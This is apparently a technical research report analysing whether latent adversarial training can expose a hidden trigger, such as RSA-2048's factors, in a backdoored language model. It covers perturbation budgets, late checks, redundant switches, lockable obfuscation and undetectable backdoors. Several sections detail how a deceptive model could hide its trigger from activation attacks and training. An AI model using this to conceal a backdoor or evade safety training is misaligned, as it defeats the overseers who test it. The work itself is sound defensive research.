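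Small perturbations often have little effect. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports that the trained models it studied gave nearly the same output throughout large regions of activation space, and that the boundaries of these regions sharpened during training. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether this stability depends on the direction of the perturbation. They perturbed layer 2 of six models and measured how large the perturbation had to be before activations near the end of the model changed substantially. A smaller perturbation was enough when it followed a single meaningful direction, such as gender or wealth, than when it mixed two of them.

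This is encouraging for the adversary, since a switch is also a single meaningful direction, but the difference is small. In their model of the results, the response depends on a sum over directions, with the component along each direction raised to a power p. A single direction would have no advantage at p = 2, and they measured p at about 2.3. For two equally sensitive directions, an equal mixture has to go 2^(1/2 − 1/2.3), or about 1.05, times as far as either direction alone to produce the same response.

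None of these experiments involved a switch that stays off on all ordinary text. The erasure in them applies to things that models write all the time. A direction that nothing writes to during training needs no clearing, so an ordinary model would probably not clear it. But someone could design a model to clear it in order to resist activation attacks.

Even deliberate erasure has a limit in modern transformers, because each layer's update has length at most M, the fixed bound from Jiang and Haghtalab's proof. Ten layers can therefore remove at most 10M along u. As the adversary raises c from zero, the value at layer 21 moves continuously from "off" to far beyond "on", so at some strength it must equal the "on" value exactly. (This is again an inference, and the push may disturb the rest of the stream enough to prevent the bad behavior.) If a single direction holds the switch, the proof's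 assumption can hold only for perturbations below a certain size, and the claim that a larger budget never helps no longer applies.

### Attacking several layers at once

The remaining assumption was that the adversary attacks only one layer. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* reports that perturbing several layers usually worked better than perturbing one. The final method perturbs four layers spread evenly through the network, each with its own budget. In the experiments on jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's refusals, these were layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of Llama-2-7B's 32.

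Attacking several layers helps against a late check because the adversary doesn't need to know where the check happens. If the result of the check appears at layer 20 and the model still uses it at layer 24, an attack at layer 24 can flip it directly. Attacking several layers can also defeat erasure, because the adversary can write along u again after an earlier layer has cleared it. With four layers and a budget of ε at each, the adversary can add up to 4ε along u in total.

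Partial results are vulnerable as well. In the toy network, an adversary who attacked between the multiplication and the comparison only had to write 3233. To prevent this, a model would have to start from the candidates after one attacked layer and finish the multiplication, comparison and response before the next. Even then, the response would pass through the next attacked layer, where the adversary could imitate it. Imitating the response would be a less specific test for a trigger, because pushing a model towards harmful text can succeed whether or not it has one.

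Attacking more layers also gives a good model more perturbations to withstand, so the budget for each layer may have to be smaller. An adversary who stops at layer 30 still misses a check that happens entirely in the last two layers. How serious these limitations are depends on how many layers the check requires.

### Can a forward pass do the check?

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, however long its input, so when it multiplies two numbers it must do most of the work in parallel rather than digit by digit. Complexity theorists study this kind of computation using threshold circuits, whose gates can test whether more than a given number of their inputs are on. The class TC0 consists of the problems that such circuits can solve in a fixed number of steps, with a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the length of the input.

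Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC^0*, lists multiplication and comparison of two numbers among the operations known to be in TC0. *Iterated multiplication in VTC^0* (2020) describes single multiplications as easy to place in the class, while division and the multiplication of many numbers took theorists much longer. The factorization check needs only single multiplications.

Long multiplication shows why a few steps are enough. To multiply two 1,024-bit numbers, the circuit first multiplies every digit of one by every digit of the other, computing about a million products in parallel. This gives 1,024 shifted rows to add up. Threshold gates can count the ones in every column at once, and since a count of up to 1,024 fits in 11 binary digits, the counts form 11 new rows. Repeating the count reduces these to four rows, then three, then two. The circuit then adds those two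 rows and compares the sum with RSA-2048. The number of counting rounds grows extremely slowly with the length of the numbers, and the constructions behind the theorem avoid that growth.

Transformers can carry out such circuits if they have enough room. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) studies transformers that receive blank tokens after the input, which give them space for parallel work. It proves that with a fixed number of layers, polynomially many blank tokens and an idealized form of attention, these transformers solve exactly the problems in TC0. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to the softmax attention that real models use, provided that numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. With constant precision, the transformers can solve only the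 problems in a smaller class, AC0, which does not include multiplication.

These theorems show that the check is possible, but not that it is practical. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, a formula about pairs of digits needs a blank token for every pair, or about four million for 2,048 input bits. The theorems also concern inputs of every length, while RSA-2048 is one number of fixed size, so the circuit itself is more informative. By the count above, the circuit needs fewer than ten rounds. If each round takes a layer or two, the check would fit easily in a model with 32 layers. It might barely fit in the eight-layer gap between two attacked layers, but probably not in the last two layers. Nobody appears to have tested this by building such a transformer.

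A transformer's fixed depth also limits which triggers it can check. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that threshold circuits of fixed depth can simulate any fixed-depth transformer whose precision grows logarithmically with its input, and Chiang extends this to much higher precision. Such transformers therefore cannot solve problems outside TC0 in a single pass. If TC0 is smaller than the class NC1, as most theorists assume, they cannot always work out in one pass whether a long formula of ANDs, ORs and NOTs is true. These limits do not rule out a factorization trigger, but they do rule out single-pass checks of triggers that require many steps in strict order.

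### When the model checks in writing or with a tool

A model can get around the limit by reasoning in text, because each new token takes another forward pass that can build on what earlier passes wrote. Merrill and Sabharwal note that written reasoning lets transformers solve sequential problems outside TC0. A model might also send the two numbers to a calculator or run a short program. Either would be a more natural way to multiply 309-digit numbers than doing it all in one pass.

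The tester's task is much easier if the model writes out the multiplication, concludes that the product is RSA-2048 and then behaves badly. The conclusion is then a line of text that the tester can type without knowing the factors. If the model relies on a tool, the tester can supply a reply that the numbers match. Both are actual inputs, so ordinary adversarial training can use them without perturbing activations.

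Developers can already do this with their own models by prefilling, which means writing the beginning of the model's answer and letting it continue. Models often act on words they did not choose. In the tests in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, harmful requests to Llama-3-8B-instruct before latent adversarial training succeeded 9% of the time when the testers only asked and 49% of the time when they also began the answer, according to an automated grader that probably overcounts.

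The model might check a verdict it did not reach itself, for example by comparing a few digits of the supplied numbers' product with the real number. A tester can prepare for that by choosing false factors whose product matches in those digits. In the toy case, 51 × 63 = 3213, which has the same first two digits and the same last digit as 3233. For RSA-2048, simple arithmetic produces false factors whose product agrees with the real number in roughly its first 150 and last 150 digits. A model could still detect the false factors by multiplying them in full within its forward passes, but then its behavior would depend on that internal result, and the tester would again have to attack the activations.

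## Can the switch lie beyond the perturbation budget?

If the model has finished its check and the attacked layer holds the result, the adversary has a switch to flip. The attack can still fail if flipping it takes a larger perturbation than the budget allows.

A reader raised this problem in a comment on Jermyn's post *Latent Adversarial Training*. If the model uses one very large activation to represent that the factors have appeared, a Surgeon limited to small changes cannot produce that value directly. It would have to make small changes to the many activations that feed into this one, and the reader suspected that finding those changes might be as hard as factoring.

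The reader is right if the earlier activations hold only the digits of the candidate factors. But if they hold a smaller version of the verdict, which a later layer amplifies, the adversary can perturb that instead.

### How far away is a switch?

In an example with invented numbers, a model writes a switch along a unit direction u, with a value of 0 for "off" and 30 for "on", and an adversary has a perturbation budget of 10. If later layers respond as in the earlier toy model, bad behavior becomes more likely than good once the value passes 15. The adversary can raise the value only from 0 to 10, which increases the probability of bad behavior from about two in a billion to about one in 800.

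The model would still pass almost every test. But the adversary has found a direction that makes bad behavior about 600,000 times more likely, and a developer who recorded probabilities as well as outputs would notice the increase. The developer could then try a larger budget along that direction. If the later layers had a sharp threshold at 15, the recorded probabilities would not show this increase.

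The length of a switch in activation space is partly arbitrary. A model could make its switch ten times larger and the weights that read it ten times smaller, and it would behave almost the same on text. The distance a perturbation must cover to flip the switch is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous the trigger is, and a budget that suits one model may be far too small for another.

How the model stores the switch also matters. If it uses one activation, that activation has to change by 30. If it spreads the switch evenly over 4,096 activations, the width of Llama-2-7B's residual stream, each entry of u is 1/64 and each activation has to change by only 30/64, or about 0.47. The table gives the smallest change that turns the switch fully on, measured in three ways.

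| Measure of the perturbation | Switch in one activation | Switch spread over 4,096 activations |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any activation | 30 | 0.47 |
| Length (square root of the sum of squares) | 30 | 30 |
| Sum of absolute changes | 30 | 1,920 |

A cap of 5 per activation, the edit size Jermyn called acceptable, would protect the switch in one activation but not the spread-out switch. His limit of about 10% of a layer's activations has the opposite effect. The adversary could then change only about 410 of the 4,096 activations and would have to move each by about 4.7, which would raise the perturbation's length from 30 to 30 × √10, or about 95.

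As a repair, the reader proposed a total budget that the Surgeon could use for large changes to a few activations or small changes to many. The reader first suggested limiting the sum of absolute changes and mentioned limiting the perturbation's length as an alternative. Limiting the sum helps against a switch in one activation, but the spread-out switch then takes up 64 times as much of the budget. The language-model experiments in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* limit the length, which treats both switches alike.

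A limit on the perturbation's length still has to be large enough to reach the switch, here at least 15. An adversary with that budget can also add a perturbation of length 15 in any other direction at the layer, including directions that no trigger uses, and a good model has to withstand all of those too.

The reader also suggested that changes in later layers could use up more of the budget. That would partly offset the greater power of late attacks, but flipping a switch that appears late would also take more of the budget.

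### Redundant copies

A model can increase the distance by keeping several copies of its switch. Suppose it writes k copies in perpendicular directions, each at distance D from "on", and behaves badly only if all of them are on. The adversary has to move every copy, so the perturbation needs a length of

√(k · D²) = D√k.

With D = 3, turning on one copy is well within a budget of 10, but turning on all twelve requires a distance of 10.4. If the later layers required only a majority, the adversary could turn on seven copies at a distance of 7.9. If any single copy were enough, the redundancy would give no protection.

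But copies usually have a common source. If the model computes the verdict once and then copies it, an adversary at an earlier layer can flip the original at a distance of 3. To prevent this, the model would have to compute the verdict separately for each copy or make the copies between two attacked layers. Placing the copies at different tokens would not help if the budget applied to each token separately.

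Attacking several layers also makes more distant switches reachable, since the budgets add up along u. Four budgets of 10 are enough to reach the switch at distance 30 if all four attacked layers come before the layer that reads it and nothing erases the additions.

### Setting the limit from the weights

Jermyn agreed with the reader's objection and replied that he would like the cap on the Surgeon's edits to depend on the Agent's weights. If inputs and weights are around 1 in size, and the network has d layers of N neurons each, activations should not get much larger than

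N^d,

because each layer can multiply them by at most about N. Jermyn wanted to cap the edits at no more than this. With 4,096 neurons per layer, the cap is already about 3 × 10^14 after four layers, far above the edit of a billion that he had wanted to rule out.

He also gave a tighter estimate, the product of the largest eigenvalues of the layers' weight matrices. The largest singular values would be safer, because a matrix can stretch some vectors by more than its largest eigenvalue. Even if each layer could stretch a vector by a factor of only 1.5, the product over 32 layers would be about 430,000.

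For modern transformers the weights give a much better bound, because each layer adds an update of length at most M. This is an inference from the fixed bound in Jiang and Haghtalab's proof. If the vectors that enter the first layer have length at most E, every vector that real text can produce after layer k has length at most E + kM. Any two of them differ by at most

2(E + kM).

A budget of this size for each token covers any change the real factors would make, no matter how large the switch is or how many copies of it the model keeps. But it also lets the adversary overwrite everything else in the activations, and even a good model couldn't be expected to withstand that.

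Jermyn's last suggestion was to charge the Surgeon for the size of its edits instead of setting a fixed limit. The adversary would then maximize something like

(damage to the Agent) − λ · (size of the edit),

where λ is the price per unit. If the damage is the logarithm of the probability of bad behavior, the adversary in the example pushes past the halfway point of 15 whenever λ is below about 0.67. This avoids ruling out distant switches in advance, but developers then have to choose λ, which is no easier than choosing a budget.

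### Very large activations in real models

The reader's picture of one enormous activation is partly realistic. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a wide range of models have a few activations thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was 2,622, against a median of 0.2. These activations appear in two fixed dimensions of the activation vector, at the first token and at the first period or line break. They emerge suddenly at layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30.

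When Sun and colleagues set four such values to zero, average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average values did no harm, because they hardly vary from one text to another. Unlike a trigger's switch, they behave like built-in constants, but they show that a language model can produce and use values far beyond a budget of 10.

A modest change upstream may be enough to produce a very large activation. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced massive activations in six models to a single number in the input of one feed-forward network, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, this number averages about 8.8 at the affected tokens, and the resulting activations reach about 400.

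To test the cause, Mao and colleagues fed random vectors into the network and moved each vector's largest value into the critical position. This produced massive activations, but moving the value to either of two other positions did not. They also prove that once the value in the critical position is large, the output grows with its square, so making the output ten times larger requires a value only about 3.2 times larger.

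An adversary would therefore need a much smaller perturbation before this network than after it. How much smaller is uncertain, because the model normalizes the vector before the network reads it, and 8.8 is the normalized value. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that only many coordinated changes can produce a large activation. A model triggered by the factors could avoid this weakness if it multiplied them, checked the product and amplified the outcome of that check, all between two attacked layers. The adversary would then have no chance to perturb the outcome while it was still small.

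### What clipping rules out

Clipping activations to the range seen in the current batch can block a perturbation that is within the budget. But Casper and colleagues use one range for all neurons, and massive activations can make that range extremely wide. In LLaMA2-7B it would run from about −1,500 to 2,600 if the batch included a first token, so a switch neuron could rise from 0 to 30 without being clipped. Casper and colleagues attacked layer 4 of the model's chat version, which also has massive activations, so clipping probably restricted their adversary very little there.

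Limiting each neuron to its own range would protect a switch stored in one neuron that is inactive on ordinary text, whatever the perturbation budget, but it would barely protect a switch spread across many neurons. Suppose ordinary activations are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the adversary tries to raise each of the 4,096 activations by 0.47. Clipping stops some of them at 1, but about 88% of the total push remains, which moves the switch to about 26.5 out of 30.

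A stricter rule could set limits along directions instead of single neurons. The spread-out switch would then be out of reach too, because its value along u is 0 on every text in the batch. But this rule has the same drawback as a penalty on unnatural activity, since it protects exactly the triggers that no training text sets off.

Casper and colleagues also tried scaling each neuron's perturbation by how much that neuron varied within the batch. A silent neuron doesn't vary, so scaling alone would have kept the adversary from moving it, but they set a minimum that let every neuron move a little. They found no clear difference between this method and an ordinary limit on the perturbation's length. This is weak evidence about silent switches, because nobody designed the triggers in those experiments to depend on one.

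### Networks that check their own activations

A model could also detect that something is wrong after the adversary flips its switch. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of AI alignment, gives two examples of how this might work. ARC uses them to show weaknesses in a method for estimating how often a model fails. Applying them to perturbations is this report's inference.

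The first example, by Thomas Read, is a network with two layers and a function h whose yes-or-no answers look random:

- The first layer takes an input x and passes on both x and h(x).
- The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the result matches the stored answer.

The output is 1 for every real input. An adversary who attacks between the layers can make the comparison fail by changing only the stored answer.

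To turn this into a trigger, let h(x) be 1 if x contains the factors and 0 otherwise. The model behaves badly only if the stored verdict and the recomputed one are both 1. In the earlier toy network with inputs 50 and 60, the adversary could change the stored verdict to 1, but the network would multiply again, get 3000 instead of 3233 and behave well. The adversary would also have to replace the candidates with the correct factors, which a larger budget does not help it do.

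But the two verdicts always agree on real inputs, so the stored one is a decoy that has no effect on how the model behaves in use. The model is effectively one that checks late, and recomputing the verdict stops the adversary only under the same conditions as any other late check. Otherwise the adversary can write the second verdict too, either in advance or after the model has computed it.

To stay hidden, the trigger also requires the model to behave well when the verdicts disagree. If the model behaved badly then, almost any change to the stored verdict would expose the bad behavior, and training could correct it. Latent adversarial training would not penalize good behavior after a mismatch.

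Eric Neyman's example is more general. A model could check whether its activations are consistent with some input. Activations computed from a real input would always pass, so the checks would affect the model's behavior only when someone changed the activations directly.

But many consistency checks are easy to satisfy. Suppose a model stores its verdict as two numbers, with a = 0 and b = 1 for "off" and a = 1 and b = 0 for "on". It behaves badly only if a is above 0.5 and a + b is within 0.1 of 1. Starting from "off", raising a alone fails the check, but the adversary can raise a to just over 0.5 and lower b to just under 0.6. This perturbation has a length of about 0.64, compared with 0.5 without the check. Like a redundant copy, a simple check like this makes the perturbation somewhat longer. The perturbation is infeasible to find only if nobody can pass the check without the factors.

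The strictest check would recompute all the earlier layers from the text and compare every activation. Mishra and colleagues' theorem suggests that this would catch nearly every perturbation, since perturbed activations almost never match those of a real prompt exactly. But it would have to repeat all those layers' computation. It would also need some tolerance, because the same model can produce slightly different activations on different hardware, and a perturbation smaller than the tolerance would pass.

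### Can the adversary change the result of the check?

Some language models can notice changes to their activations to a limited extent. Researchers test this by adding a vector that represents a concept, such as "bread", and asking the model whether it detects an injected thought. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey suggests that models may have a mechanism that responds to activations that are unexpected in context. Training never includes injected vectors, so such a mechanism would have developed for another purpose.

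*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces this ability in Gemma3-27B, which has 62 layers. When researchers added a vector at layer 37, features in the next few layers responded to it and suppressed "gate" features in layers 45 to 61. The gates normally make the model answer "no", so suppressing them let it report the injection. Resetting the gates to their normal values cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the suppressed gate values into a run without an injection made the model report one up to 25% of the time.

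So in this model researchers could change the result of the check as well as the activations being checked. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They added a vector at one of ten positions and asked three other models to name the position. Resetting 32 attention heads in each model's middle layers, between 2.8% and 4.2% of its heads, suppressed the reports, even when heads in a later layer still received information about the position.

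An adversary limited to an earlier layer could not reset the gates directly, but it could look for perturbations that the check misses. Gemma3-27B detected some concepts almost every time and others never, and its detection rate was below 32% for 258 of the 500 concepts tested. Training a model to detect injections leaves gaps too. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to report added vectors, and the best detected 95.5% of the vectors for new concepts. But Gemma 2 9B detected less than 10% of vectors that pointed well away from those used in training, even though they were equally long.

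Detecting a perturbation also did not help these models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa pushed five of the trained models towards wrong answers, and the pushes succeeded more often than in the original models. For Gemma 2 9B, the success rate rose from 14% to 40%. This was partly because strong pushes made the original models incoherent, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. To hide a trigger, a model would need to behave well when it detects a perturbation, and training these models to report injections did not teach them to do that.

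McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found some resistance without special training. They steered Llama-3.3-70B towards irrelevant topics, and in 3.8% of trials it interrupted itself and gave a better answer while the steering continued. Setting 26 internal features to zero reduced this to 2.8%. Much of the effect seems to come from the model reading its own off-topic text, since an unperturbed model also corrected itself when given an off-topic beginning. A check that relies on text already written would act too late if the model's first few words did the harm.

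## Can the behaviour be locked so that there is no switch to flip?

The attacks considered so far work because the factors only determine when the model behaves badly. The weights already contain everything needed to produce the bad behaviour, so an adversary who forces the model into the "condition met" state gets the same result as someone who has the factors. If the model also needed the factors to produce the behaviour, forcing it into that state would produce only noise.

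A small change to the toy network that responds to 53 and 61 removes the switch. Suppose its bad behaviour is to output a secret number, 2718. Instead of storing 2718, the network stores 8079 and subtracts the four-digit number that the two candidates form. With 53 and 61 it outputs 8079 − 5361 = 2718. With 50 and 60 it outputs 8079 − 5060 = 3019, which is not the secret. The network never compares anything with 3233, so there is no comparison result for an adversary to overwrite. An adversary who changes the activations can make the network output any number, but cannot tell which number is the secret without working out the factors of 3233.

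Subtraction is a weak lock because anyone who guesses part of the message also learns part of the key. Cryptographers have proved that much stronger locks exist if certain mathematical problems are hard.

### What lockable obfuscation guarantees

An ideal obfuscator would rewrite a program so that people who have its code learn nothing they could not learn by running it. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can do this for every program. Wichs and Zirdelis (2017), in *Obfuscating Compute-and-Compare Programs under LWE*, showed that something close to it is possible for a large class of programs. Each program in the class contains a function f, a target value y and a message z. Given an input x, it outputs

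z if f(x) = y, and nothing otherwise.

Goyal, Koppula and Waters independently reached essentially the same result in *Lockable Obfuscation* (2017), where they call y the lock value. In the factorization example, f would read two numbers from the text, y would be the pair of correct factors, and z would be the harmful content.

Both papers define security by comparison with a dummy program. A simulator builds the dummy from the sizes of f, y and z, without seeing any of them. The theorem is that

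Obf(f, y, z) ≈ Sim(sizes of f, y and z),

where ≈ means that no efficient algorithm can tell the two programs apart with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

The proof assumes that learning with errors (LWE) is hard. Roughly, the problem is to solve a large system of linear equations in which each equation is off by a small random amount. The newer encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers rely on related problems. The theorem also requires y to look random to the adversary. Goyal and colleagues draw y uniformly at random, independently of f and z. Wichs and Zirdelis allow other choices, as long as y looks random enough to someone who knows f and z.

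Extracting the message without the lock value would contradict the theorem. Suppose the message z is a random 128-bit string, and an efficient adversary recovers it from the obfuscated program one time in a hundred. Given the dummy, the same adversary would succeed with probability only 2^−128, because the dummy is made without using z. Someone who knows z could then tell the two programs apart by running the adversary and checking its answer, which the theorem rules out.

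Neither paper discusses activation perturbations, but we can infer that the guarantee covers them. If a network carries out an obfuscated program, an inner search over its activations is another efficient algorithm that starts from the program's code. It therefore cannot find z, no matter which layers it attacks, how many it attacks at once or how large its budget is. The earlier argument about late checks did not cover attacks on several layers.

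The guarantee covers only the secrecy of f, y and z. An adversary with a large enough budget can still make the network output some other string. If the obfuscated program is one part of a larger model, the rest of that model is as open to attack as before.

Wichs and Zirdelis argue that a program can be worth building even if some users can never get anything from it, because others may know more about y, and the program works for them. In Christiano's example, everyone would know enough to use the program once someone published the factors.

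### Do the factors of a published number qualify?

For the theorem to protect the lock, y has to be the pair of factors. If f multiplied the two candidates and y were their product, y would be public and the theorem would give no protection. The toy network had the same weakness when the adversary could write 3233 into it.

If y is the pair of factors of a published number N, then N determines y completely, so y has no randomness left for someone who knows N and has unlimited time. The main theorem of Wichs and Zirdelis requires only pseudo-entropy, a weaker condition than true randomness. It means that no efficient algorithm can tell y apart from a value that really is uncertain given everything the adversary knows. The factors fail this test too, because anyone can multiply a pair and check whether the product is N. A pair that was still uncertain given N would usually give a different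 product.

Another version of the theorem does cover the factors. It requires only that y be unpredictable, meaning no efficient algorithm can find it with more than negligible probability. For the product of two large random primes, this is the usual assumption that factoring is hard.

This version also needs a pseudorandom generator that turns any unpredictable value into a long string that looks random. Such generators exist if one treats a hash function as perfectly random, or if a certain elliptic-curve problem is exponentially hard. The version by Goyal and colleagues does not cover the factors directly, because its lock value must be independent of the program.

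The factors of a published number can therefore serve as a lock value, but this requires stronger assumptions than LWE. As with late checks, the theorem proves nothing about RSA-2048 in particular.

The obfuscator also takes y as an input, so whoever builds the lock must know the factors. In the toy example, the builder needed 5361 to calculate 8079, whereas the original network needed only 3233. This does not rule out a lock on RSA-2048, since ordinary public-key encryption lets anyone encrypt a message under such a number without knowing its factors. Lockable obfuscation also has the advantage of hiding f, so someone who inspects the model cannot see what condition triggers the behaviour.

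Cryptographers have proposed witness encryption for puzzles in general. It encrypts a message so that anyone with a solution to the puzzle can read it. But the standard definition, which Wichs and Zirdelis use, guarantees secrecy only when the puzzle has no solution. If a trigger can fire, its puzzle has a solution, so the definition alone would not protect the message.

### Backdoors that no efficient inspection finds

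A trigger can also be hard to find even when there is no locked message. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company could plant a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing a few of its digits. The paper examines whether the bank could ever find out.

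One of their theorems applies to any classifier. The company adds a check for a digital signature, a string that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. When an input contains a valid signature, the check determines the classifier's output. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ, even with a full description of the backdoored one. Christiano made the same point with an example but no proof.

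This theorem does not prevent activation attacks, though. The result of the check controls the output, so the network has a switch, and Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide it from someone who reads the weights. An adversary who perturbs activations after the check can flip the switch without a signature.

Their other main result hides the backdoor from people who can see all the weights. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that draws the first layer of a small network at random and trains only the output layer. The company follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. If certain lattice problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can tell the resulting network from a clean one. Someone with the key can still flip the classification of any input by adding a secret vector to it.

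We can again infer from the theorem that any efficient activation attack must succeed about equally often on backdoored and clean networks. Suppose an efficient search over activations made 90% of backdoored networks misbehave but only 10% of clean ones. Running it once would then correctly tell whether a network was backdoored nine times out of ten, which contradicts the theorem.

The theorem allows that common success rate to be high or low. Here it can be high, because the backdoor works by reversing the sign of every hidden activation, and an adversary with a large enough budget can do the same to a clean network. But the attack's success would not show which network had a backdoor. If developers then trained both networks against the attack, they still could not tell them apart, and without the key they could not check whether training had removed the backdoor.

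Undetectable backdoors can sometimes be removed. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that averaging a classifier's answers over random noise around the input can neutralize a backdoor without finding it, if the data are smooth enough and the trigger changes the input by less than the noise does. This helps little against a trigger made of two 309-digit numbers in a prompt. Latent adversarial training might remove a backdoor with such a trigger, because it does not require the trigger to be a small change to the input.

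Another of their theorems shows that any network can be rewritten, with one extra layer, so that gradient descent never changes its weights, whatever loss the developer computes from the network's ordinary outputs. The theorem does not settle whether the weights would also stay fixed in latent adversarial training, where the adversary disturbs the activations as well. In any case, a developer would notice a model that training could not change.

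A hidden backdoor may also give its owner less power than it seems to. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that for random Fourier features, an adversary without the key can use ordinary input search to efficiently find inputs that fool the network at least as well as those made with the key, even though the backdoor is undetectable.

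In their own construction, only the key holder can find the failures. It works for deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m, whose later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and whose inputs are whole numbers from a limited range. The weights are then so close in distribution to clean ones that even unlimited computing power would barely help to tell them apart. The key is a vector, and adding it to any input leaves the output almost unchanged. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no one else can efficiently find two different inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. The key holder's advantage grows exponentially with n/m.

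This network has no switch to flip. After the first layer, the altered input produces almost the same activations as the original, so no later layer holds any record that someone used the key. Latent adversarial training at a later layer could not fix this, because the later layers receive nearly identical vectors and must give nearly identical answers. But this failure differs from the one that worried Christiano, because the network confuses two inputs it should distinguish and does not start any new harmful behavior.

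### Detecting a trigger when it arrives

So far the inspector has had the model but not the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task, which is to recognize the trigger when someone finally uses it. They define the task as a game about functions with yes-or-no outputs:

1. An attacker chooses an original function f and a distribution of inputs.
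2. A random draw from that distribution selects the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that gives the wrong answer on x* but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each half the time, and must work out which.

The defender sees the full description of the function. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it would pick two functions that almost agree, leaving no way to tell which was the original. In ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, f stands for a fully cooperative model and f* for one that cooperates only while it appears to be in training.

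A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if ε is below about 1 divided by the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a class of functions can fit. The defender trains several new models on samples of the given function's answers, then compares their majority vote on the given input with the function's answer. If the two differ, the input is probably the trigger.

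A defender limited to polynomial time can fail, however, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. An attacker can then choose polynomial-size Boolean circuits for which no such defender does more than negligibly better than guessing (Theorem 5.2 in ARC's summary, 5.5 in the paper). Circuits of this kind can express roughly what neural networks can. Indistinguishability obfuscation is weaker than ideal obfuscation and guarantees only that two circuits which compute the same function look alike after obfuscation.

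In outline, the attacker uses an f whose answers look random to anyone without a secret key. The proof then turns "f with a random input" into "f* with the trigger" by changes that no efficient defender can notice:

- Replacing the random input with the trigger makes no difference, because the trigger was also drawn at random.
- Replacing f with a circuit that stores its answer on the trigger separately leaves the function unchanged, so obfuscation hides the replacement.
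- Reversing the stored answer gives f*. The rest of the circuit contains no usable information about what the answer should be, so the wrong one looks just as plausible.

The theorem covers activation perturbations, because an efficient defender may also change values inside the circuit and follow the effects. The circuit's response to these changes provides no usable evidence that the input is a trigger, even though the defender, unlike the tester in Christiano's factorization example, already has the trigger.

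The theorem also implies that no efficient method, including latent adversarial training, can restore the original answer on the trigger in every backdoored circuit while leaving clean circuits almost unchanged. If one could, a defender could apply it to the given circuit and compare the answers on the given input before and after. A changed answer would reveal the trigger, but by the theorem no efficient defender can detect it.

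However, latent adversarial training aims at something easier than restoring the original answer. The answers in the proof are random-looking bits, and neither value is recognizably bad. An overseer can recognize bad behaviour when a language model gives someone instructions for a weapon, and a refusal would be good enough whatever the original model would have said. The theorem does not rule out training that only replaces recognizably bad answers with refusals.

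The result is also about the worst case, and some functions are easy to defend. For decision trees of polynomial size with uniformly random inputs, Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender only has to check how deep in the tree the input ends up. They use the term "mechanistic" for defenses like this, which examine how a function computes its answer. ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce the exact circuits in the proof, and suggests that information about the training process might help a defender.

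Obfuscation is not the only way to avoid a conspicuous switch. Thomas Read found a simple example, which looks like this with four inputs that are each 0 or 1:

f = x3 AND x4

f* = (((x1 OR (x4 AND x2)) AND x2) OR (x4 AND x3)) AND x3

The two formulas disagree only on the input 1110. The obvious way to write f* would include a part that computes x1 AND x2 AND x3. In a longer version with n inputs, the corresponding part would almost never be on, so it would stand out as a switch. In Read's version, every gate receives each combination of its own inputs at least one time in eight, however long the formula is, so a defender who looked for rare internal events would find none.

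An activation attack still works on this formula. On the input 0110, both formulas give 0. If the adversary changes the result of the first OR in f* from 0 to 1, the output becomes 1, as it would on the trigger. But changing x4 inside the clean formula also makes its output 1, so a successful attack again doesn't prove that there is a backdoor.

### What a lock leaves exposed

A lock protects specific content, but much of what would make a capable model dangerous is general ability. If a model needs to write software, persuade people and plan ahead for its ordinary work, those abilities are in its weights in usable form. A trigger would only have to direct them at a harmful goal, and the decision to do so may be a switch that an adversary can flip. This reply to the locking argument is an inference that no theorem establishes.

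Suppose the locked message is an instruction to copy a company's files to a certain address. The adversary cannot recover the address. But once the factors have unlocked the instruction, later layers must carry it out, and the adversary can give those layers a different instruction to copy files. If the model follows that instruction, training can teach it not to. This training may also stop the locked instruction from working, provided that the mechanism condition holds and both instructions affect the model's behaviour through the same later stage.

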